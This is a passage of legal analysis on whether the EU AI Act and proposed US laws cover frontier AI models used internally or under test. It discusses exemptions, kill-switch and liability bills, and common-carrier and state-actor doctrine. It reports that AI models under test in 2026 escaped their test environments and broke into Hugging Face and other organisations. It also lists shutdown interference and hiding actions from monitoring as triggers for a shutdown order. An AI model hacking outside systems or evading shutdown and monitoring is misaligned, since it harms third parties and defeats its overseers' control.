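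The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo suggests borrowing from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under REACH, scaling up a production process in a pilot plant is product-oriented research. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, while using a large model to improve the company's next product would not.

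Another possible guide besides REACH is the EU's data protection regulation, under which courts are to interpret scientific research "in a broad manner", including technological development and privately funded work. Under that definition, much of OpenAI's internal work would count as scientific research. The developer would still have to show that it built the particular model for research alone, which would be difficult if it also plans to sell the model.

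The readings lead to different results mainly for ordinary work inside the company.

| What the developer does | Pistillo's reading | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model only to study deception | Exempt under Article 2(6) | Exempt |
| Tests an unreleased model before anyone uses it for work | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Exempt |
| Lets its Dublin staff use an unreleased agent to write code | Covered | No model duties, because the process is purely internal |
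| Uses an unreleased model to choose what European users see | Covered | Covered, under the Commission's guidelines |

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development only until the developer puts the system into service or places the model on the market. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a provider's duties to apply throughout a model's life, beginning with the large initial training run. A developer that eventually sells a model with systemic risk in Europe therefore has to be able to show that it assessed the risks during development, while one that never sells it can argue that those duties never began.

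### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the attack on Hugging Face. Whether the AI Act applies to that model depends on whether the Act covers internal use.

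Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the Act's rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The official was responding to some lawyers' argument that the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still being tested.

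The official did not set out the legal reasoning, but the position seems to need three premises.

1. Article 2(8) protects a test only while the model stays inside the test environment.
2. A model that acts outside it can affect the EU market even if the developer has offered it to nobody.
3. Such an effect is enough to bring the model under the Act.

The first premise has better support than the lawyers' objection suggests. The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, and conditions are plainly real once a model is inside another company's servers. The developer would reply that the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI did not plan to try out its models on Hugging Face. A court might accept this, although a company that carefully arranges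 a real-world trial would then have more duties than one that conducts one by accident.

The second premise is a question of fact. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris, and many European companies download models from it. The Commission could probably show some effect in the Union, but the official did not say how large an effect would be enough.

The third premise is the weakest. Even if the exemption ends, the Act applies only when one of its triggers is met, and "affecting the market" is not one of them. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use. Nobody supplied a model to Hugging Face, which was the victim of an attack and did not use the model. The Act does cover foreign AI systems whose output is used in the Union, but that provision does not mention general-purpose models. A company also hardly "uses" the output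 of an agent that breaks into its servers.

The official's rule would also take effect too late to do much good. If the Act applies only after a model has escaped, a developer has no duty under it to contain the model. The Commission could punish a slow report or a poor response, but it could not easily punish the weak test environment that let the model escape.

The Commission has better arguments, but each depends on facts about the particular model. Anthropic said the Claude models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. It has released the first two. Article 2(8) applies only to activity before a model is first offered in Europe, so it does not cover a test that took place after that point. Anthropic would by then have had a provider's duty to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. If the test came first, Anthropic could rely on Article 2(8) for the test,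 but the Commission could still examine how Anthropic had assessed the model's risks during development.

The Commission might be able to cover even an internal-only model, because its guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as a single model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model it sells in France, then on the Commission's view OpenAI had already placed the research model on the market. If it came from a new run, the Commission would instead have to show that staff in the Union were using the research model for their work before the incident, and rely on Recital 97.

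Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which Punto Informatico interprets as a commitment to reduce risks and report incidents. But Kwon and Casper point out that the code applies only to general-purpose models that the Act already covers. Signing the code therefore cannot bring an internal model within its scope.

The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did in July, because it could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after both had disclosed their incidents. That argument would be much harder to make against a fine for an incomplete answer to a question that the Commission asked in November.

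Other laws can still apply to the incidents. The FTC, for example, can investigate what the companies told the public about their safeguards without deciding whether the models under test were on any market.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes officials who said on 31 July that they were in contact with both companies and would see whether to follow up more formally. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers in late August.

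On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays Euronews' account that the AI Office sent the companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed in Dublin that day that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but she did not name the companies.

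These were probably not new requests. Their three subjects match those of the August questions, and on 9 October Virkkunen had already told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Punto Informatico reported that the AI Office sent the requests on the panel's advice, but the requests may have come before the advice.

In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen gave a clearer account of the order of the requests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the earlier requests were general and went to the largest companies, and that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. On Friday 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe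 and which models were involved.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Kwon and Casper described this information gap in January, except that here the developers may lack the information too.

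Virkkunen also said that the Commission could open investigations after its requests for information. Press reports in early December suggested that formal proceedings might follow. In those proceedings, the Commission would have to explain why the Act covers each model. A company might raise the issue sooner by refusing to answer a request. OpenAI, for example, could argue that only a model's provider has to answer, and that it never became the provider of its internal research model. If the Commission then fined it for refusing, OpenAI could ask the EU's courts to decide whether the Act covers internal use.

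## Whether danger alone brings a sale under public control

When a developer sells access to a model that can break into computer networks, much of the risk falls on people who took no part in the sale, such as patients whose hospital loses its records. Many supporters of regulation argue that such a sale is a public matter, even if both seller and buyer are private companies. Some conclude that a legislature may regulate the sale, while others go further and conclude that an existing agency already can.

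### Why danger does not give an agency power

The argument easily supports regulation by a legislature. US states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety. Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so danger alone does not authorize it to act. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. Congress passed the ban again a year later but limited it to guns that had moved in interstate or foreign commerce. Selling model access over the internet is plainly commerce, so Congress could regulate it, subject to the First Amendment and other constitutional limits.

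An agency also needs a statute that gives it power over the sale. As the tobacco case showed, a product's danger can be a good reason to grant that power, but it doesn't prove that the legislature has granted it. Developers sometimes make the opposite mistake of assuming that if no agency can stop a sale today, the legislature can't either, when it may still be entitled to.

The FTC can act against deception and prosecutors can charge hackers, but neither power lets officials stop an American company from selling a model to other Americans just because the model is dangerous. Even the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted only foreigners' access. These powers only partly support President Trump's statement in September 2026 that existing authorities already provided adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, as reported in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI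 giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### Laws that list dangerous things

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. In 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

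Under these rules, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of about 60 "select agents", including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. An organisation has to register before it possesses, uses or transfers any of them, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. A supplier needs approval before each transfer. The rules apply whether or not anyone pays, so a drug company, a university and a federal laboratory all have to register. There are specific exceptions, such as one that lets a researcher hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering.

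BIS's export controls on intrusion software also define what they cover by its danger, but they apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. Intrusion software evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its defences, to take or change data or to make the computer run an outsider's instructions. The controls list systems "specially designed" to create, control or deliver this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

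BIS's first draft, in 2015, alarmed security researchers, who often have to send each other working attack code to get a flaw fixed. Its 2021 rule therefore leaves out technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Another exception lets exporters supply most private customers abroad without a licence. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will attack systems without their owners' permission. It also excludes many government customers, and most private ones in China and Russia.

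A general-purpose model fits poorly on either kind of list because what it can do depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards, and users may discover new abilities months after its release. The danger can also shrink as companies repair the flaws the model is good at finding. By contrast, a laboratory can test whether a vial contains Ebola virus, and the answer will be the same next year.

The phrase "specially designed" is another obstacle. A model that can write attack code can usually also do many harmless tasks, and BIS's definition of the phrase excludes some software that its maker developed for general purposes. A version that a company had trained and sold only for breaking into networks would be much more likely to meet the definition. The select agent rules present a different problem because they are based on possession. If Congress put a model on a similar list, everyone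 who had downloaded the weights would have to register, but customers who only had online access would not, because they would not possess the model.

Congress could list abilities instead of naming models, but it would then need a test for them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban "superintelligence". Their definition includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models exceed people at some tasks and fail at others, so a regulator would have to decide which tasks count.

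### A developer's own danger rating

Developers rate the dangers of their own models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Two days after announcing this rating, OpenAI began supplying selected organisations with a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests.

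OpenAI's rating of Astra gave no regulator jurisdiction, because no statute uses OpenAI's scale. Federal agencies would have had the same powers over Astra if OpenAI had rated it one level lower, at "High".

A rating can still have legal consequences in other ways. Under California's SB 53, a large developer would break the law if it skipped the safeguards its published framework prescribes for a Critical model. A bank's contract with a developer might let the bank cancel if the developer raises a model's rating. The FTC could bring a deception case if a developer advertised a rating it knew to be false. In a lawsuit after an attack, a high rating would be strong evidence that the developer knew what its model could do.

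Congress could make developers' own danger ratings a trigger for regulation, but each developer would then have a reason to rate its models lower, because candid ratings would bring more regulation. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem, provided the developer did not choose and pay the evaluator.

### The bill to let Homeland Security order shutdowns

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes Lieu as wanting the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than government officials, would carry out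 a shutdown order.

According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill covers a company that

1. operates an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices,
2. offers the system to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and
3. together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

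Even a bill about loss of control therefore bases its coverage on commercial activity. It probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally or publishes for download. If Homeland Security counted revenue separately for each system, a new model would also fall outside the bill at first, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The department could change these definitions by rule.

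The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if a system interferes with a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage through unintended conduct. The wording on unintended goals is broad enough to include some minor failures. But danger alone would not be grounds for an order, so OpenAI's rating of Astra would not have been enough.

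The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which OpenAI's agents had left. OpenAI would rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

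The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, keep the order proportionate to the incident, and report to Congress. The order could require anything from closing one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. If the department did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

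The main objection is that asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and ignoring it could cost up to $20 million a day. A company might have to cut off hospitals and banks before any judge has examined the evidence. Doing so is easy to defend when an agent is attacking a power grid, but much harder when it has merely pursued an unintended goal in an office.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. If it doesn't, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

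### The Senate liability bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would rely on courts instead of an emergency order. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules:

- An operator is liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
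- A developer is criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

The rule for developers would partly fill the gap that Paul Ohm described to senators, since prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a developer meant its agent to enter a particular system. OpenAI would struggle to deny that it knew about Astra's abilities, because it rated them Critical. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to block a developer or operator that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence.

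Under the bill, the government has to prove its case at an ordinary trial before a court can punish anyone. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability" at a hearing on 30 September. This bill is milder, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence, whereas strict liability applies even to a careful company. But nobody yet knows which safeguards against hacking a court would consider reasonable.

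RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that heavy liability would slow American companies in a race with China. It also compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. By Ferguson's reasoning, that comparison fits a customer's attack on a clinic but not a break-in by a developer's own agents during a test. Hawley argues, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that developers who expected to pay for the damage would train their agents more carefully.

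The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*. The contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes harm to businesses as well as consumers. The bill might therefore help victims such as the dental clinics, which may not count as consumers under the FTC Act.

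### Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom

In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave a working group two months to suggest ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic replied with a letter dated 15 October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central proposal, that "the government should be able to ask a court to block" a model if a review finds a serious risk.

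Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this would work. Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state attorney general. If the attorney general saw an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, they could ask a court to suspend the model's further development or its use, including use inside the company. Unlike Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act, the attorney general would not have to wait for an incident.

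The main safeguard is that a judge decides before the company has to stop. Anthropic also wants to make the evaluators more independent. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of hiring evaluators directly, and the state would rate the evaluators and could assign them at random or by rotation. Evaluators would get about as much access as banks give their outside auditors.

The strongest objection is that a judge would have to predict a catastrophe, perhaps from tests that experts interpret differently. The word "imminent" makes this especially difficult, because a model might be able to help design a weapon months before anyone asks it to. Anthropic's draft federal bill has a more definite threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, but a court would still have to estimate how likely such harm was. In the recommendations it sent Newsom on 20 October,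 OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but did not propose letting the government block a model.

Anthropic accepts in its letter that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, so Reuters' *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* is misleading when it reports that the company opposed any requirement to build kill switches. A later version of the story, Rozen's *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, explains that Anthropic was concerned about a "false sense of security". Anthropic would rather disable one agent or cut off one customer where that is enough.

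The letter is only a recommendation. California's legislature would have to turn it into a statute, which a federal law might then override.

### What the three proposals would cover

The proposals differ most in whether officials have to wait for harm, as three examples show.

| Example | Kill Switch Act | Hawley and Murphy's bill | Anthropic's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rates its model Critical, and nothing has happened | No order | No liability, but evidence of knowledge if an attack follows | A court could block it if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
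| Agents under test break into another company | Disputed because of the testing exclusion | Likely, if the developer was reckless | Only if the incident reveals such a risk |
| A customer uses a model to steal a dental clinic's records | No, unless the losses are enormous | The customer is liable; the developer too if its safeguards were unreasonable | No, because the harm is too small |

Senate negotiators have also discussed a plan that would let the government block a model's release and the company then challenge the decision in court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would have to go to court first, so any delay would work against the government. The negotiators also discussed a duty of care and limits on state enforcement, but Congress left for its election break without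 acting.

Trump, who resists new rules on AI, could also veto any federal bill. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate next year. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says they might get some help from sceptical Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also says there are openings for bipartisan legislation, but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

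### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating frontier developers as companies, which avoids some of the trouble with lists because a regulator would not have to decide whether each new model is dangerous enough to cover. The regulator could instead examine how the company isolates its tests, who can copy its weights and what its internal agents may do, much as a bank supervisor examines a bank's controls without approving every loan.

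The incidents of summer 2026 support this approach. Several models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the main weakness was the environment in which OpenAI tested them, so a rule about one model would have missed much of the problem.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also preempt some state laws, would base only some of its controls on danger. WLRN reports that the bill's audit requirements would depend on a company's revenue and resources. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover work on models the company had never offered to anyone.

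However, a company's size is an imperfect guide to danger. Suppose a law covered every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A large firm that made only harmless translation models would have to comply, while five people who downloaded a powerful model and removed its safeguards would not. Raising or lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the five people may have spent almost nothing. A law against the harmful use would be a better way to regulate them.

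## When a private business is treated as serving a public function

Frontier models may become so important to banks, hospitals and power companies that their developers no longer look like ordinary private businesses. People who argue that such a business serves a public function draw on three separate ideas in US law. Courts once described some businesses as "affected with a public interest", which meant that a legislature could control their prices. A common carrier serves all comers on standard terms and owes them duties in return. A state actor is a private body that must respect constitutional rights because the law treats its conduct as the government's. A company can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and a regulator can have jurisdiction over a company that fits none of them.

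### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

In 1871 Illinois capped the price of storing grain in Chicago's elevators. Ira Munn and George Scott, who owned one of the elevators, argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed a phrase from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Waite thought this happened when the owner used the property in a way that affected the community at large.

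Companies then began to argue that their own businesses were not of this kind. A meat packer did so successfully in *Wolff Packing Co. v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923). Kansas had declared that making food, clothing and fuel was affected with a public interest, and had created a special court to settle wage disputes in those industries. That court ordered Wolff, a small company that had lost $100,000 the year before, to raise its wages. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, described three groups of businesses that had a public character:

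1. those with privileges granted by the state, such as railways and utilities,
2. a few trades that governments had regulated since early times, such as inns, cabs and grist mills, and
3. those on which the public had since become unusually dependent.

Taft held that a legislature could not make a business public just by declaring it so. He added that an ordinary shopkeeper "may sell or not sell as he likes", a freedom that usually separates private businesses from those with a public character. He didn't decide whether food preparation belonged in the third group, because Kansas could not impose wages in this way even if it did.

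Under Taft's approach, a developer could have resisted a law on model access by arguing that it sells an ordinary product in a competitive market. The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that defence in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). New York's Milk Control Board had set the retail price of milk at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, and a court convicted him. He argued that a state could fix prices only for utilities, monopolies and similar businesses.

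Justice Owen Roberts agreed that the milk trade was neither a utility nor a monopoly, but he upheld the conviction. He wrote that businesses "affected with a public interest" form "no closed class", and that Hale's phrase meant only that the state had an adequate reason to regulate. Munn and Scott had run their elevator as private citizens without a public franchise. The Court had later upheld similar price controls in North Dakota, where about 600 elevators stood along one railway line and competition was keen.

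Since *Nebbia*, a law regulating a business has satisfied due process if it is reasonably related to a proper purpose and is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. Congress or a state would therefore not have to show that AI is a utility before regulating access to models, or even the price of that access. Other constitutional limits still apply, and an agency still needs a statute that authorizes it to act.

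### Common carriers and the choice of customers

Common carriage still matters because some statutes use the term, as in the FTC's exemption for common carriers. A carrier traditionally has to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, charge reasonable prices and avoid unjust discrimination between customers.

The best-known modern test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (*NARUC*, 1976). The FCC had required cable television companies to lease part of their capacity to paying customers, and it wanted to stop the states from regulating some two-way uses of that capacity. The Communications Act left common carriage within a single state to state regulators, so the FCC's jurisdiction depended on whether the cable companies would be acting as common carriers. The court held that they would be and ruled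 against the FCC.

Under *NARUC*, a communications company acts as a common carrier if

1. it offers to serve all potential customers alike, instead of deciding in each case whether and on what terms to serve, and
2. its customers send information "of their own design and choosing".

A company can meet the first condition through its ordinary practice, even if no law requires it to serve everyone. The D.C. Circuit also judged each activity separately, as the Ninth Circuit later did with AT&T's telephone and data services.

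General model access meets the first condition fairly well, because anyone who accepts the terms can buy a subscription at the published price. A developer that bans certain uses may still meet it. The cable companies in *NARUC* had to prohibit gambling and obscenity on their leased channels, and the court still treated them as common carriers.

The second condition is harder for model access to meet. A telephone company transmits what the caller says, whereas a model generates text that the customer did not write. The Communications Act now defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". Model access almost certainly falls outside that definition, so the FCC could not regulate it as common carriage under the present Act. But this condition applies only to communications, and a legislature could leave it out of a new AI law.

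Restricted access usually fails the first condition because the developer reviews each applicant and decides whether to accept it. A service with few customers can still meet the condition. In 1966 the North Carolina Supreme Court held that a mobile telephone service was a public utility, although its permit allowed only 45 customers and a survey had found 33 likely subscribers. The operator was willing to serve everyone who applied until it ran out of capacity.

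A developer might likewise offer a model that finds software flaws, at a published price, to any licensed bank that passes a security audit. It would then look like a specialised carrier for banks, even if only 30 signed up. If it turned away one bank because it distrusted the management, and gave another a discount in return for publicity, it would look like a private seller.

This makes the *NARUC* test a poor protection against gatekeepers. A developer that chooses its customers arbitrarily is less likely to count as a common carrier than one that treats them all alike, so the duty to serve is least likely to apply to the companies where it is most needed. A legislature could impose that duty, but an agency may lack the authority to do so on its own. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the FCC had no authority to make cable companies set aside public access channels. Congress gave that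 power to state and local governments in 1984.

### When the Constitution binds a private company

Most constitutional rights protect people only against the government. A newspaper that refuses to print a letter does not violate the First Amendment, for example, but a city that bans the letter may. Justice Brett Kavanaugh set out three main exceptions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private body can be a state actor when

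- it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed,
- the government compels it to take a particular action, or
- it acts jointly with the government.

The classic example of a private business treated as serving a public function is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). A shipbuilding company owned the town of Chickasaw, Alabama, including its streets and sidewalks. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature there without the company's permission, and a state court convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that because the company was running a town, it could not ban her literature any more than an ordinary town could.

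Few other functions qualify. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a private electricity company cut off a customer for not paying her bills. She argued that due process entitled her to notice and a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that the company was not a state actor, even though it had at least a partial monopoly and the state regulated it heavily.

*Halleck* concerned a private nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public access television channels in Manhattan. The nonprofit suspended two producers after disputes that began with a film criticising it. They sued under the First Amendment and lost 5–4. Kavanaugh wrote that governments had never been the only ones to run such channels, and that neither the city's choice of operator nor the state's detailed rules made the nonprofit a state actor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city had acquired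 rights in the channels and had hired the nonprofit to manage a public forum, so the nonprofit had taken on the city's constitutional duties.

Kavanaugh also noted that the nonprofit still had to obey state law and its contracts. Likewise, a developer that is not a state actor must still obey the FTC Act and every other statute that covers it.

### A developer that chooses which banks to protect

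Suppose a Californian developer has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in the software that banks and power companies use. The developer supplies the model to 40 of these companies but refuses a credit union in Ohio without giving a reason. Criminals may soon have similar tools, so the refusal could leave the credit union's members exposed to attack.

If the developer itself chose not to sell the credit union a better way to check its software, the credit union almost certainly has no constitutional claim. Protecting computer networks serves the public, but private security companies have sold that protection for decades. The developer's importance does not change this, and neither would a monopoly, since even cutting off someone's electricity can be a private decision.

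The credit union could still look for another law that the refusal breaks. A seller may not refuse a contract because of the buyer's race, for instance. Antitrust law generally lets companies choose their customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists that use refusals to keep out rivals. The credit union does not compete with the developer, so those exceptions would probably not help it.

### A list that the government has approved

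The answer can change if officials help to choose the customers. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). New York's Medicaid programme paid for poor patients' care in private nursing homes. When a home decided that a patient needed less care, it could move the patient somewhere cheaper, and the state would adjust its payments. Patients argued that the state was responsible for these decisions and had to ensure they received notice and a hearing.

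The U.S. Supreme Court held that the transfers were private decisions, even though the state licensed the homes, paid the medical expenses of more than 90% of their patients, and could penalise homes that gave unnecessary care. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has used coercive power or given such significant encouragement that the law must treat the choice as the state's. Approving of a decision, or failing to object, is not enough. The doctors had relied on their own medical judgment, and the regulations did not let officials approve or reject a particular transfer.

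This last point distinguishes the nursing homes from a developer that needs official approval for each customer. In the credit union example, much depends on how the customer list came about.

| How the developer's customers are chosen | Who is probably responsible for the refusal |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses them and informs the government | The developer |
| Officials comment on the developer's list but cannot reject anyone | The developer, unless they threatened it |
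| Officials can reject a name, and the law forbids the developer to supply anyone they reject | The government, if it rejected the credit union |
| Officials write the list, and the developer may supply only those on it | The government, if it left the credit union off |
| The credit union is on the official list, but the developer still refuses | The developer |

The last row matters because a government that permits a developer to supply a customer has not ordered it to do so. Even where the government is responsible, the credit union may have to sue officials instead of the developer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and nearby states, has held that a private company does not normally become liable as a state actor just by obeying a law that applies to everyone.

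Both kinds of list existed in June 2026. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. An unlisted foreign bank could have blamed the government for its exclusion, since Anthropic still needed a licence to supply it. An unlisted American bank would have had a weaker argument, because the controls formally restricted only supply to foreign persons.

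OpenAI had received no public order when it limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners the same day. A bank it turned away would therefore have had to show that OpenAI had no real choice. The bank could have cited the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier. But OpenAI might equally have agreed because it wanted the government's help with testing, and a court would probably want evidence of a specific demand.

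Even if the credit union proved that the government made the decision, it would still have to show that the decision was unlawful. It could claim a right to a hearing only if it were legally entitled to the model, and hoping to buy the model does not create an entitlement. It could also claim unequal treatment, but officials usually need only a rational reason for distinguishing between businesses, and limited testing capacity would probably be enough. Its best claim may be that the agency exceeded its authority under the statute, which it could argue without relying on the Constitution.

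### Threats to make a company drop a customer

Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services. It claimed she had threatened to use her powers against insurers unless they stopped doing business with the NRA, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. New York has since placed its new office for supervising frontier developers in the same department.

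The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, Sotomayor relied on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors to drop titles it disliked. An official who cannot punish speech directly may not punish it by threatening a third party.

The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses that the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true because the case had not gone to trial. The case never went to trial because in 2025 the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the suit, holding that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

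Officials may still try to persuade a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line between convincing and coercing as fine. Courts commonly consider the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

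If an official told the developer to drop a bank because its chief executive had criticised the president, and hinted that an export order might follow if the developer refused, the bank would have a strong claim against the official under *Vullo*. The bank would have this claim even though the developer was free to drop it for its own reasons. If the official instead warned that foreign hackers controlled the bank's network, *Vullo* would not help the bank, because the official would not be punishing speech. The ruling limits what officials may do, but it does not turn the company they threaten into a state actor.

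### How English courts treat private bodies

English courts can review some private bodies' decisions for illegality, irrationality and unfair procedure. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), a company bidding for a printing firm challenged a ruling by the Takeover Panel. The panel policed company takeovers, though no statute or contract then gave it any powers. The Court of Appeal held that it could review the panel's decisions because the panel's work was public in nature and the government had built its own regulation around the panel. The bidder still lost because the panel had done nothing wrong.

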